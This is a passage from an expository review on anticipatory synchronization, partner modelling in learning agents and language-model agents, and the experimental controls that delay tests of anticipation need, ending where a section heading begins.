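The prime means "rate of change". The rule *f*, which is the same for both systems, determines how each moves when left alone. The follower does not affect the driver. The rest of the second line is the coupling term, which compares the driver's present state with the follower's state a time τ earlier, and *k* sets how strongly the follower responds to the difference.

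Suppose the follower is τ ahead, so that *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + τ). A time τ ago, the follower was where the driver is now, so *y*(*t* − τ) = *x*(*t*) and the coupling term is zero. That leaves *y*′(*t*) = *f*(*y*(*t*)), which holds because it is the driver's own equation at time *t* + τ. The follower therefore stays τ ahead without further correction, even though its equation contains no future values.

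The follower also has to return to this lead after a disturbance. Calvo and colleagues first consider a driver and follower that both naturally move at the same constant speed. If Δ is the follower's distance from its ideal position, then Δ′(*t*) = −*k*Δ(*t* − τ), so the follower corrects the error it had τ earlier. The error dies away only if *k*τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With *k* at 2 per second, the delay must be less than about 0.79 seconds. With a longer delay, the follower keeps correcting an old error after it has passed its ideal position, and its swings grow.

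A chaotic driver imposes a second limit. Its motion isn't random, but small differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, so the coupling has to reduce errors faster than the driver's dynamics enlarge them. If small differences grow at a rate *A*, Calvo and colleagues' stability condition implies that the lead must be shorter than 1/*A*, the time in which a difference grows about 2.7-fold. In their step-by-step version, the maximum lead is nine steps if differences grow by 10% per step and one step if they grow by 50%. If differences double at every step, no lead is possible.

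The feedback can have a range of delays instead of a single one. Ortiz del Campo, Galla and Toral (2026), in *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay*, spread the feedback evenly over delays from 0.1 to 1.1 time units. The follower no longer copied its chaotic driver exactly, but it still ran about 0.58 units ahead, close to the average delay of 0.6. This makes the effect more plausible in a nervous system, where signals take routes of different lengths.

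Some leads have a simpler cause: the follower receives a signal before that signal affects the driver. In another arrangement that Calvo and colleagues describe, the driver's own past affects it only after a delay, while the same signal reaches the follower at once. In theory, the follower's lead can be as long as the driver's delay, however long that is. A game-playing agent that could observe its opponent's queue of pending actions would have the same advantage.

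### Weak and strong anticipation

Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, use this effect to develop Dubois's distinction between weak and strong anticipation. In weak anticipation, a system uses a model of whatever it is anticipating. In strong anticipation, the lead arises from the way the system is connected to what it anticipates. The terms describe where the anticipation comes from, not how early or accurate it is.

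Their example is a baseball outfielder running to catch a ball. A fielder using weak anticipation would estimate the ball's initial speed and direction, calculate where and when it will land, and run there. A fielder using strong anticipation could instead watch how quickly the ball's image rises.

Without air resistance, a ball that stays in the air for a time *T* and has horizontal speed *u* is at height *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2 at time *t*, and at horizontal distance *u*(*T* − *t*) from its landing point, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a fielder standing at the landing point, the ratio of height to distance is *gt*/(2*u*), which increases at a constant rate. If the ratio increases at a growing rate, the ball will pass overhead and the fielder should back up, but if the increase slows, the ball will fall short and the fielder should run forward.

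A fielder who runs so that the ball's image keeps rising steadily will reach the landing point without calculating where it is. The run anticipates the landing because it starts well before the ball comes down, but it is a reaction to the image's movement. Stepp and Turvey conclude that strong anticipation belongs to the fielder and ball as a single system, and that it is purely reactive at some level of description. In an earlier paper, *Anticipating synchronization as an alternative to the internal model* (2008), they had argued that coping with a delay doesn't by itself show that someone has an internal model.

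### People with delayed feedback

Stepp (2009), in *Anticipation in feedback-delayed manual tracking of a chaotic oscillator*, gave ten people a task much like steering the toy car. A blue square moved around a computer screen in ellipses whose size and speed varied chaotically. Participants used a stylus to try to keep a green square on top of the blue one. The green square responded to the stylus after a delay of 20 ms to 1 second.

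At a delay of 20 ms, participants' hands trailed the target. At 200 and 400 ms, their hands led it, and over this range the lead grew by about 44 ms for every extra 100 ms of delay. In a typical trial at 400 ms, the hand was about 180 ms ahead of the target, so the green square was about 220 ms behind it. This may be why participants said they were trailing the target even when their hands were ahead of it. At delays of 600 ms or more, performance was too erratic to show a consistent lead or lag.

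Stepp points out that people led by less at a 200 ms delay than they managed at 400 ms, although a longer lead would have brought the squares closer together. Stepp sees this as a link to simulated systems that show anticipatory synchronization, which also lead in proportion to the delay. But people would behave the same way if they predicted the target's path and consistently allowed for less than half the delay.

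Studies of practice suggest that people learn to predict. In *Behavioral and physiological correlates of kinetically tracking a chaotic target*, participants at first reacted to sudden turns in the target's path but came to anticipate them. *Adaptation to visual feedback delays in manual tracking* (2006) reports that people made smaller errors over five days of practice with a delay, and attributes this to changes in their predictive movements. A coupling with a fixed strength and delay wouldn't improve with practice, although practice might also adjust the coupling.

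In *Interpersonal Anticipatory Synchronization*, Washburn, Kallen and colleagues (2015) replaced the computer's target with a person. In each of 11 pairs, one participant moved a hand in irregular ellipses while the other, the follower, tried to move in time. The two sat back to back and watched both movements as dots on their own screens. The follower saw their own dot with an added delay of 0, 200, 400 or 600 ms.

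Followers did not lead when there was no added delay. With a 200 ms delay they alternated between leading and lagging, and at 400 ms they led on average. At 600 ms they led slightly, but coordination was poor. The results were similar to those with the computer's target, but here the person setting the pace could respond to the follower. Washburn and colleagues showed that person the follower's dot either live or with the same delay, and found no difference in coordination. But they never hid the dot, so that person may have been partly following the follower.

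### An avatar that follows people

We can inspect everything an artificial follower does, unlike a human one. *Feedback delays can enhance anticipatory synchronization in human-machine interaction* (Washburn, Kallen and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual avatar whose arm moved like a weight on a spring. A coupling term also pulled the arm according to the difference between the participant's current hand position and the avatar's position a set time earlier.

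Seventeen students wearing virtual reality headsets sat facing the avatar. For one minute at each of five delays between 27 and 400 ms, they made roughly circular arm movements, trying to vary the speed and size unpredictably. The avatar lagged behind them at the shortest delay, but its average lag shrank as the delay increased and was almost zero at 400 ms.

The avatar also led intermittently, which this average does not show. At a delay of 107 ms, it switched between leading and lagging. From 200 ms onwards, its most common position in the cycle was slightly ahead of the participant's, though coordination became less stable at 400 ms. *Anticipatory Synchronization in Artificial Agents* (Washburn, Kallen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report, says that the avatar achieved anticipation with 8 of the 17 participants.

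Participants could see the avatar throughout and probably adapted to it. Someone who drifted into the avatar's rhythm would have been easier to lead, though Washburn and colleagues suggest that adaptation could also have disrupted the avatar's anticipation. The participants' movements also weren't always as unpredictable as intended. At the shortest delay, fewer than half met the researchers' criterion for chaos, compared with 59% to 76% at the other delays.

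The avatar still shows that a system can sometimes lead a person without learning anything about them. It used the same spring with everyone and could not learn during or between trials. Its design did draw on some general knowledge of how people would move, because the researchers chose the spring's stiffness to suit the average pace of the practice movements, about one cycle every 3.4 seconds.

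### Is the follower's own motion a model?

A defender of internal models can reply that the follower does predict, because its own dynamics serve as the model. Once the coupling term vanishes, the follower applies the rule *f* to a state the driver hasn't reached yet. If *f* is also the driver's rule, the follower is simulating the driver's future.

Some researchers who study the effect describe it in similar terms. Washburn and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the follower can be understood as embodying the driver's dynamics. *Synchronization-based control for a collaborative robot* describes a robot arm that uses this kind of coupling to lead its target, and calls the follower's dynamics "the internal model".

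The follower's equation also resembles methods that clearly rely on models. Stepp and Turvey's own example of weak anticipation is the Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating a changing state. It uses a model to predict the next state and corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives. The follower's equation has the same two parts, with *f*(*y*) moving the state forward and the coupling term correcting it. The Smith predictor, another of these methods, even delays a copy of its own prediction to compare it with late feedback.

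Stepp and Turvey argue that the coupling term contains no model of either system, and that the follower doesn't have to share the driver's rule. In one of their simulations, a simple oscillator with two variables anticipated a chaotic driver with three. But the follower made a large error when the driver abruptly changed course.

We can see how little the follower needs to know by removing its rule altogether, leaving only the coupling:

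*y*′(*t*) = *k*[*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ)]

Suppose the driver moves at a constant speed *v*. Once the follower settles at the same speed, the difference in the brackets must equal *v*/*k*, so the follower leads by a time τ − 1/*k*. If τ is 0.5 seconds and *k* is 2.5 per second, the lead is 0.1 seconds. Since *k*τ must still be less than π/2, the lead can't exceed about 36% of the delay. A follower with the correct speed built in would lead by the full delay.

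Sharing the driver's dynamics therefore lengthens the follower's lead, but a follower that doesn't share them can still have a shorter lead. Even without shared dynamics, the difference in the brackets depends on the driver's speed and keeps the follower moving at that speed. So the difference might count as an internal model, but not as a partner model, because any driver moving at that speed would produce the same difference.

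*Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* also describes a system that is hard to classify as either a model or a coupling. Its simulated tracker receives late information about a target, uses the target's speed to extrapolate its position, and follows smooth back-and-forth motion about as well as people do. Extrapolating from speed is a simple form of prediction, although the paper presents it as an alternative to an internal model of the target.

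Disconnecting a follower from its driver doesn't establish whether the follower has an internal model of the driver. People often take behaviour that continues without its usual stimulus as evidence of such a model, as when an animal keeps its daily rhythm in constant darkness. When Stepp and Turvey disconnected a simulated follower from its driver, it kept anticipating the driver for a while before drifting away. How long this lasts depends on how closely the two systems' dynamics match, so the result can be cited both for and against an internal model.

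### What this means for delay tests

The followers in these experiments received delayed information about themselves but nearly current information about their drivers, apart from the delays in people's own senses and muscles. In a typical delay test, the agent's information about itself is as old as its information about its partner. With a delay of *d*, the coupling term becomes *k*[*x*(*t* − *d*) − *y*(*t* − *d*)], which is zero when *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*). The follower then keeps level with the driver instead of running ahead.

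More generally, the lead equals the delay in the follower's feedback about itself minus the delay in the driver's signal, as the analysis in *Anticipatory synchronization with variable time delay and reset* (2008) implies. Engineers can use this lead to cancel a delay. In *Anticipation from sensation*, a simulated arm uses it to compensate for slow sensors.

A follower can pass a delay test just by keeping level with its driver, because each of its movements then fits one that it could not yet have observed. The agents that travelled round the circular track together in Fernando and colleagues' simulation may have relied on something similar. But they could feel only whether they were touching, so they had much less information for correcting their movements than a follower that receives its driver's position.

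The logic of the test still holds, because the limit on anticipation applies to a coupling as much as to any other policy. A follower can run ahead of a chaotic driver because the driver's past determines its near future.

Calvo and colleagues describe an apparent exception, in which followers anticipate pulses even though random disturbances cause the driver to fire at unpredictable times. But the same disturbances reach both driver and follower, so the follower may just be reacting to them sooner. An experimenter who overlooked this shared input would wrongly conclude that the follower was using the driver's past behaviour to anticipate it.

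Anticipatory synchronization makes anticipation weaker evidence that an agent has modelled its partner, especially when the movement is continuous. A moment from now, a moving hand will usually be close to where its current motion would take it, so a tendency to keep moving, combined with small corrections, can be enough to keep up with it.

Discrete choices don't always have this continuity. If a partner repeats the cycle left, left, right, a follower can't gradually drift towards the correct move. It would need the cycle built in. It could then compare its own earlier moves with its partner's current ones, skip a move when they differed, and wait for each correction to take effect before making another. Eventually it would reach the right place in the cycle. This follower would anticipate through a coupling, but it would also contain an accurate description of its partner's habit.

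Recording discrete actions isn't enough to rule the effect out, because a continuous process may produce them. Calvo and colleagues converted their chaotic driver and follower into pulse generators, each producing a pulse whenever an underlying variable passed a threshold. The driver's pulses had no regular rhythm, yet the follower produced each one six steps before the driver did, because the coupling used the underlying variables. A follower that received only the pulses would have had far less information about the driver.

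Both kinds of behaviour can occur in one game. In Footsies, an agent could use a coupling to keep its distance from an opponent moving smoothly back and forth. But a coupling to the opponent's position wouldn't let the agent anticipate when an opponent standing still was about to attack.

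## Do agents that anticipate carry a model of their partner?

Coupling alone can keep a system in time with its partner or even ahead of it, so timing can't show whether an agent has a partner model. Researchers have looked for other evidence by examining agents' memories and disabling the parts that are supposed to predict the partner. There is also a mathematical argument that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their environment behaves, and that environment may include their partner.

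### Finding a partner in an agent's memory

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for partner models in agents that weren't designed to have them. The agents played Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make and serve as many soups as they can. Each agent was a recurrent network, rewarded for the soups the pair delivered and, early in training, for steps such as putting onions in the pot.

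The partner's policy was fixed, but its speed varied between episodes. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and others were the reverse. The learning agent couldn't see these speeds directly, but it could assign its partner to either task.

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested the agents in five kitchen layouts, with partners they hadn't met in training. The agents delivered more soup than agents without memory and agents trained with only one partner, and were better at keeping each partner on the task it did faster.

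In another test, the partner's strengths reversed halfway through a 600-step episode. In all three layouts tested, soup production rose again after the change, and the agent moved its partner to the other task. The agents had practised with changes of this kind in about half of their training episodes.

An agent could achieve much of this with a simple rule. If it switched its partner to the other task whenever the partner took too long, the partner would end up mostly on the task it does faster, and the agent would adapt when the partner changed. The agent would only need to track how long it had been waiting.

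Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the agents remembered. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict some fact from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. If the probe predicts the fact accurately on new data, the activity must contain information about it. Riera and colleagues used a similar method on Moshi to predict when the other copy would pause.

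The probes used the agent's memory to predict how fast its partner was at each task. At the start of an episode they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner. The data covered 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in every layout. The same partners appeared in the probes' training and test data, so a probe could have succeeded partly by recognising individual partners.

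### Why control over the partner mattered

The probes were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign tasks. They were least accurate for agents that had met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign tasks. Even agents that had trained with only one partner had more information about speed in their memories than this second group.

Mon-Williams and colleagues' explanation is that when an agent can assign tasks, its best choice depends on what its partner is good at, so training favours networks that keep track of the partner's abilities. This information is less useful to an agent that can't assign tasks. On the circular track, Fernando and colleagues' agents could also influence each other, but each had only one partner, so there were no differences between partners to learn.

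Control may also have given the agents better information. An agent can find out how fast its partner is at each task by moving the partner from one to the other. Comparing this agent with one that observed the same assignments but could not change them would separate these explanations, because the observer would have the same information but less reason to remember it.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which received only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. Their partners varied in how often they acted at random. The blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence of partner modelling, but training with unreliable partners could also have taught the agents a cautious routine that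 works with almost any partner.

### Decodable information may go unused

An agent has a partner model only if it uses that model to predict its partner, and a probe can't show this. For example, agents trained with a single partner never had a reason to distinguish fast partners from slow ones, yet probes of their memories could still partly tell the partners apart.

A recurrent network mixes each new observation into its memory, and a fast partner produces different observations from a slow one, so even an untrained network would probably retain some trace of its partner's speed. Running the same probes on untrained networks would show how much of the accuracy came from learning, which can't be determined from probes trained on random numbers because they only measure chance accuracy.

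A more direct test is to change the information and see what the agent does. For example, a researcher could edit the agent's memory so that the probe's output changes from "fast at preparing" to "fast at serving". If the agent then sends its partner to serve, it was probably using the information that the probe detects. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't try this, but they suggest a related experiment in which an agent starts an episode with the memory it had at the end of an earlier one. That memory should help if the partner is the same.

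Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe this kind of intervention as the usual way to establish that a network uses a representation. They also warn that it can be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone edits its representation of the world comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This objection is weaker for the narrower question of whether an agent uses the information a probe reads, because we can check whether the agent reassigns its partner.

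### Removing a partner model

It's easier to intervene when the designers have built the partner model as a separate component. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, did this with agents competing for food on an 11-by-11 grid. An agent could see only two or five squares in any direction. Limited sight has much the same effect as a delay, because an agent can't react to what its opponent does out of view.

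After each game, Petran and Edelkamp labelled every moment with the food the opponent went on to reach. They used these labels to train a network that predicts a probability map of where the opponent is heading. The agent's policy received this map along with its own observations.

They had to train the predictor in advance on games between scripted players. In early trials without this step, the policy learned to ignore the map while it was still mostly noise, and didn't start using it later. The agent in those trials had an opponent model, in that one of its parts was learning to predict the opponent, but the model didn't influence what the agent did.

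Petran and Edelkamp then replaced the map with zeros in trained agents. The table shows the difference in food collected per game between these agents and similar ones that never had a predictor, when playing the opponent that both had trained against. Whether training without the predictor was stable depended mainly on how many steps of reward the learning algorithm used directly.

| Map | Range of vision | Training without predictor | Advantage with prediction | Advantage with prediction removed |
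|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse food | 2 squares | Stable | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Sparse food | 5 squares | Stable | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Sparse food | 2 squares | Unstable | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Sparse food | 5 squares | Unstable | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Dense food | 2 squares | Unstable | +0.57 | +0.53 |

Where training was stable, the agents depended on the predictor's map while playing. Without it, they did worse than agents that had never had one, especially when they couldn't see far. Where training was unstable, the agents kept much of their advantage without the predictor's map, and nearly all of it on the dense map. In these cases, the predictor had mostly helped the policy learn. So an agent may play well because it had an opponent model during training, even if it hardly uses the model now.

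Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that an empty map was unfamiliar to the agents and may have confused them as well as depriving them of information. A map taken from a different game would have looked more normal. The predictor also received past observations that the comparison agents didn't, so some of its advantage may have come from memory. With only three training runs per setting, the smaller differences are unreliable.

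The benefit of predicting also depended on the opponent. One opponent could see the whole grid and raced to the food nearest the agent. When training was stable, the predictor made almost no difference against this opponent (+0.12 and +0.02). Petran and Edelkamp point out that this opponent's goal depends on where the agent is, which the agent already knows.

Knowing where opponents are can be nearly as useful as knowing where they are going, even when they have goals of their own. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both types of agent a map of estimated positions on the sparse grid, the predictor's average advantage fell from 0.96 to 0.04 at the longer range of vision, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 at the shorter range.

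### What a capable agent has to know

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They also prove that one can recover this model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

The theorem is about an agent that can follow many different instructions. The agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states, each reachable from any other. The probabilities that govern what happens next never change. An instruction can require a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals and can offer alternatives. On every such instruction, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

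The method works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Take the partner that repeats its previous move with probability 0.9, and suppose that we want to recover this number from the agent. We tell the agent to watch the next 20 occasions on which the partner has just gone left. It can succeed in either of two ways, and its first action commits it to one of them:

- the partner goes left again at most *r* times;
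- the partner goes left again more than *r* times.

We then repeat the question with different values of *r*. At *r* = 17 the second bet is better, with a 68% chance of success. At *r* = 18 the first is better, with a 61% chance. An agent that always chooses the better bet will switch from the second to the first at *r* = 18, and 18/20 is 0.9. To choose correctly, the agent must have some information equivalent to the probability, which it hasn't told us.

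If the agent sometimes chooses the worse bet, the estimate is less precise. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each of the 20 occasions counts as two sub-goals and the first action as one more, so *n* is 41. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.07. With 200 occasions, the error is at most 0.02. Agents that can pursue longer sequences of goals must therefore have more accurate models.

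Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments they can't fully observe. The theorem applies to a randomising agent only if it achieves more than half the best possible success rate, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two bets every time and reveal nothing.

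Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. Suppose an optimal agent would rather bet that its partner will repeat itself 21 times in a row than that the partner will switch next time, but would rather bet on the switch than on 22 repeats. The partner's probability of switching must then be between 10.0% and 10.3%.

The theorem for hidden environments doesn't show that agents keep track of a partner they can't see. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the instructions refer to the true states, not to what the agent observes. The agent can achieve the goals by moving at random, since there is no time limit, and needs its knowledge only to choose the right bet at the start. Cifuentes notes that if the instructions referred to observations instead, an agent that could see nothing wouldn't need to know how the world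 worked.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, about agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices place no limits on what any of the probabilities might be, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

Most delay tests reward this kind of short-sighted choice. When an agent has to match its partner's moves, copying is the best policy whether the partner repeats itself 60% or 99% of the time. An observer who knows that the partner can't respond to the agent's current move can infer from the copying only that the partner repeats itself more often than not. The delay makes the agent predict further ahead, but each prediction still matters for only one choice.

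The second theorem shows that an agent can pass a delay test without an accurate model of its partner's habits, but an agent that passes may still have one. The agents in most of these experiments also can't be tested in the way the first theorem requires, because they learned to pursue only one goal, such as winning a fight, and can't be offered a bet about anything else.

Richens and colleagues' first theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model. They note that it does not show that the agent uses this model to plan or knows what its policy encodes.

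### Is the partner part of the environment?

Neither theorem includes a partner, but mathematically the environment is whatever determines the next state. If the partner's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, its choices are part of the environment's probabilities, and a sufficiently general agent must have learned them. Like the Melee predictor built by Firoiu and colleagues, the model recovered from such an agent wouldn't represent the partner separately from the rest of the environment.

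Many interesting partners break the theorem's assumptions. If the partner has a memory, the state has to include what it remembers, which the agent usually can't see. If the partner is learning, as both agents were on the circular track, the probabilities change over time.

The theorem doesn't apply to the partners in Overcooked, even though their policies were fixed. Each partner has its own speeds, so the state has to include them. The theorem requires that the agent be able to get from one such state to another, but an agent can't turn a slow partner into a fast one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where a separate partner model would be most useful, in which an agent meets a series of partners and has to find out what each is like.

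### Asking language models to predict their partners

A language model can state what it expects its partner to do, so researchers can ask for a prediction and test whether the prediction helps. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, using pairs of agents on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both agents, one playing a human and the other a robot. The agents couldn't talk to each other.

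Szlatincsán and colleagues created eight conditions by independently varying whether agents could see what their partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether they shared what they knew about the locations of objects, and whether they had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. The researchers repeated all eight conditions with four language models, which gave 16 comparisons between agents that had to predict and agents that didn't.

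Requiring a prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Language model | No extra information | Shared object locations | Saw partner's activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.9 | +1.9 | −2.2 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −4.4 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −7.1 | −6.6 | −5.2 | −2.4 |

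Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the individual differences are uncertain, and the one increase is within the margin of error. But if prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 experiments.

The researchers suggest that agents acted on their predictions too readily. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch a cup may leave the cup where it is. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, since its losses shrank as its predictions became more accurate, but the Llama models showed no such pattern.

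Prediction could also have hurt performance simply because it required longer instructions and the agents had to fit their reasoning about both partners into the same limit of 250 tokens per decision. The harm may be smaller for stronger models that have more information about their surroundings. When the two Llama models could see every object in the house, prediction lowered the larger one's results by at most 1.6 points and the smaller one's by up to 6.2.

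Seeing what the partner was doing helped more than predicting it. This information alone made agents move objects unnecessarily less often with all four models. With DeepSeek, the share of such actions fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated mainly by reacting to each other.

This is compatible with Petran and Edelkamp's results, in which agents often did better with predictions. Their policy trained with the predictions for thousands of games and could learn how much to rely on them, while the language models had no training on the task. Their predictor also gave the policy access to past observations that it wouldn't otherwise have had. The language models' predictions came from the same text they already used to choose their actions, so the predictions added no information and could at best have made the existing information easier to use.

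### Recognising an action or anticipating the next one

Szlatincsán and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the predictions, which depended heavily on what they counted as correct. The agents make decisions at different times, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually partway through an action. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup to a table and the human predicts that it will "navigate to the table". The robot is already doing that, and its next action will be to put the cup down.

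Under the lenient scoring rule, a prediction is correct if it matches either the partner's current action or its next one. Under the strict rule, only the next action counts. Average accuracy at predicting the type of action fell from about 43% under the lenient rule to 27% under the strict one, so more than a third of the apparent success had come from recognising what the partner was already doing.

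How much seeing the partner seems to help also depends on the scoring rule. With the larger Llama model, seeing the partner's activity raised accuracy by about 14 points under the lenient rule but only about 7 under the strict one. When the agents could see every object in the house, seeing the partner's activity raised lenient accuracy by 7 to 9 points but didn't improve strict accuracy.

Even the strict rule may give an agent some credit for recognising what its partner is doing rather than anticipating it. Once a partner has finished its work for good, the only correct prediction is that it is done. Between 13% and 40% of predictions, depending on the run, came after this point, and an agent that could see its partner standing idle might have got them right by recognition alone.

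The models that worked best with their partners weren't the best at predicting them. DeepSeek had the highest success rate, but when the agents had no extra information, its robot was the worst at predicting the partner's type of action. Talking about the partner also doesn't show that an agent understands it. When DeepSeek had to make predictions, it mentioned its partner at almost every decision, yet it completed fewer tasks.

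### When anticipation and partner models go together

An agent has most reason to learn about a particular partner when its partners differ, when those differences affect what it should do, and when it can't tell what to do just by looking. In Overcooked, partners varied in speed, and assigning tasks made the differences matter. In the foraging game, fog often hid the opponent, which made prediction more useful. An action delay also makes prediction more useful, but it doesn't make partners differ or make their differences matter. With a single partner, an agent can get by with a habit that suits that partner. The Footsies agents had no memory, so they could anticipate only what a typical opponent would do.

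An agent can also know a lot about its partner without being able to anticipate the partner's next move. For example, it can know that a cook is quick at serving but not whether the cook will step left or right. To pass a delay test, an agent needs information about the partner's behaviour over the next few steps, whereas the Overcooked probes tested for a trait that stayed the same for hundreds of steps.

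An experiment could test for both anticipation and a partner model by adding an action delay to a game in which partners habitually move in different ways. If the agent anticipates each partner correctly, researchers could transplant its memory of one partner into an episode with another. If the agent then made mistakes consistent with expecting the new partner to move like the first, it would be using a partner model to anticipate.

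## Which controls does a delay test need?

Transplanting an agent's memory takes a lot of work, which would be wasted if the agent's early actions had a trivial cause. For example, the delay might be shorter than the experimenters think, or the partner might be following the agent. Each rival explanation predicts that a particular change to the experiment will destroy the match between the agent's actions and its partner's moves.

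### Is the delay as long as intended?

Information about the partner can reach the agent sooner than the experimenters intended. Suppose they delay the agent's view of its partner by two steps but report the agent's reward immediately. If the agent earns a point for each match, it can work out its partner's latest move from the reward and its own last move, so the delay is really one step. Delaying the agent's actions instead, as Fernando and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the agent's response is delayed however it gets its information.

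To measure the true delay, experimenters can have the partner toss a coin at every step and train a fresh agent to repeat the toss from *k* steps earlier. If the delay is two steps, the agent can't beat 50% when *k* is 0 or 1 but can reach 100% when *k* is 2. If it also beats 50% when *k* is 1, information about the toss is leaking to it early. Over 10,000 tosses, a guesser's score would rarely differ from 50% by more than 1 percentage point, so even a leak that helped only occasionally would show up.

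The equivalent control for people is to time their fastest responses to an unpredictable signal. The signal should be of the same kind as the partner's, since reaction times differ between the senses.

### Shared clocks and cues

Two people can move in time with each other because they hear the same music. In *Reciprocity and alignment*, Dumas and Fairhurst (2021) use the term "spurious coupling" for similarity that comes only from shared input. They give the example of people watching the same film, whose brain activity can rise and fall together although they aren't interacting.

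In a simulation, the start of the episode can act as a shared cue. If both players begin every episode by repeating the cycle left, left, right, they match perfectly at any delay without any information about each other. The control is to remove the cue or shift it for one player. If the partner starts its cycle at a random point, an agent that only counts steps will match every move in a third of episodes and one move in three in the rest, for an average of 56%. An agent that watches its partner can still synchronise with it.

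Experimenters can also look for shared cues in data they already have by comparing the agent's actions in one episode with the partner's moves in another. If the actions and moves match more often than each player's overall preference for left or right would predict, some shared influence other than the players themselves must be affecting both. The comparison won't detect a cue that changes from one episode to the next.

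### Replacing the partner with a recording

An agent may match moves it hasn't yet seen only because its partner is adapting to it. Suppose the agent ignores its partner and repeats its own last move 90% of the time, while the partner copies the agent's move from one step earlier. Their moves will match 90% of the time, however long the agent's delay.

If the experimenters replace a partner that follows the agent with a recording of that partner's moves from another episode, the match rate falls to 50%, because the recording can't respond to what the agent does.

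Developmental psychologists have used recordings in this way since the 1980s to test whether babies notice that someone is responding to them. *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* describes the original experiment, by Murray and Trevarthen, in which four two-month-olds and their mothers saw each other over closed-circuit television. The infants looked significantly less at a replay of their mother's earlier behaviour than at her live image. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* presents the replay as a stricter test than having the mother go silent and expressionless, which could upset an infant for other reasons. In the replay, she still smiles and talks, but not in response to the infant.

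Infants might also look away because they are getting tired. *Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds* (Nadel, Carchon and colleagues, 1999) controls for this by following the replay with a second live period, in which a tired infant's interest wouldn't recover.

Stormark and Braarud, in *Behavioral responses to in and out of phase communication*, alternated three live periods with two replays. In the first replay the infant watched a recording of the mother, and in the second the mother watched a recording of the infant. During the live periods, infants aged two to three months looked at their mother's face for longer than at everything else combined, but in both replays they looked elsewhere for just as long. In the second replay the infants still saw their mother live, so their loss of interest can't be due to something odd about a recorded image. Her behaviour no longer fitted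 theirs because she was responding to a recording.

Not every study has found this effect. In *Effects of Stimulus Contingency in Infant-Adult Interactions*, 14 five-month-olds who saw a 90-second replay of their mother behaved no differently from 14 who saw her live throughout. An infant's mood may also matter, since Braarud and Stormark (2006), in *Expression of negative affect during face-to-face interaction*, found the effect only in the calmer half of their infants.

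A replay changes both what the mother does and when she does it. In *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, Henning and Striano changed only the timing, by delaying the mother's image and voice by one second. Infants aged three and six months looked at her 41.9% of the time with the delay and 57.9% without it. Mothers didn't reliably change their behaviour when the infant's image was delayed instead.

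These studies measure whether an infant notices that its partner has stopped responding. In a delay test, the recording shows whether the agent's success depended on its partner's responses, although there are two complications.

Replaying a recording of the partner's moves doesn't work as a control if the agent's policy is deterministic and the episode starts in the same way. The agent will receive the same observations and make the same moves as in the original episode, so its moves will match the partner's as well as before, even if the partner had been following the agent. The experimenters therefore need to use a recording from a different episode or force the agent to make a few random moves.

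A fall in the match rate also doesn't prove that the agent wasn't anticipating. It may have correctly anticipated how its partner would respond to it, and a recording doesn't respond. A steady match rate during the replay is therefore more informative than a fall, though rigid agents can also maintain their match rate. In *Adaptability and Diversity in Simulated Turn-taking Behaviour*, agents with regular turn-taking were much less sensitive to whether their partner was live or recorded than agents with chaotic turn-taking, but the regular agents could cope with fewer new partners.

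### Why a lead doesn't show who is anticipating

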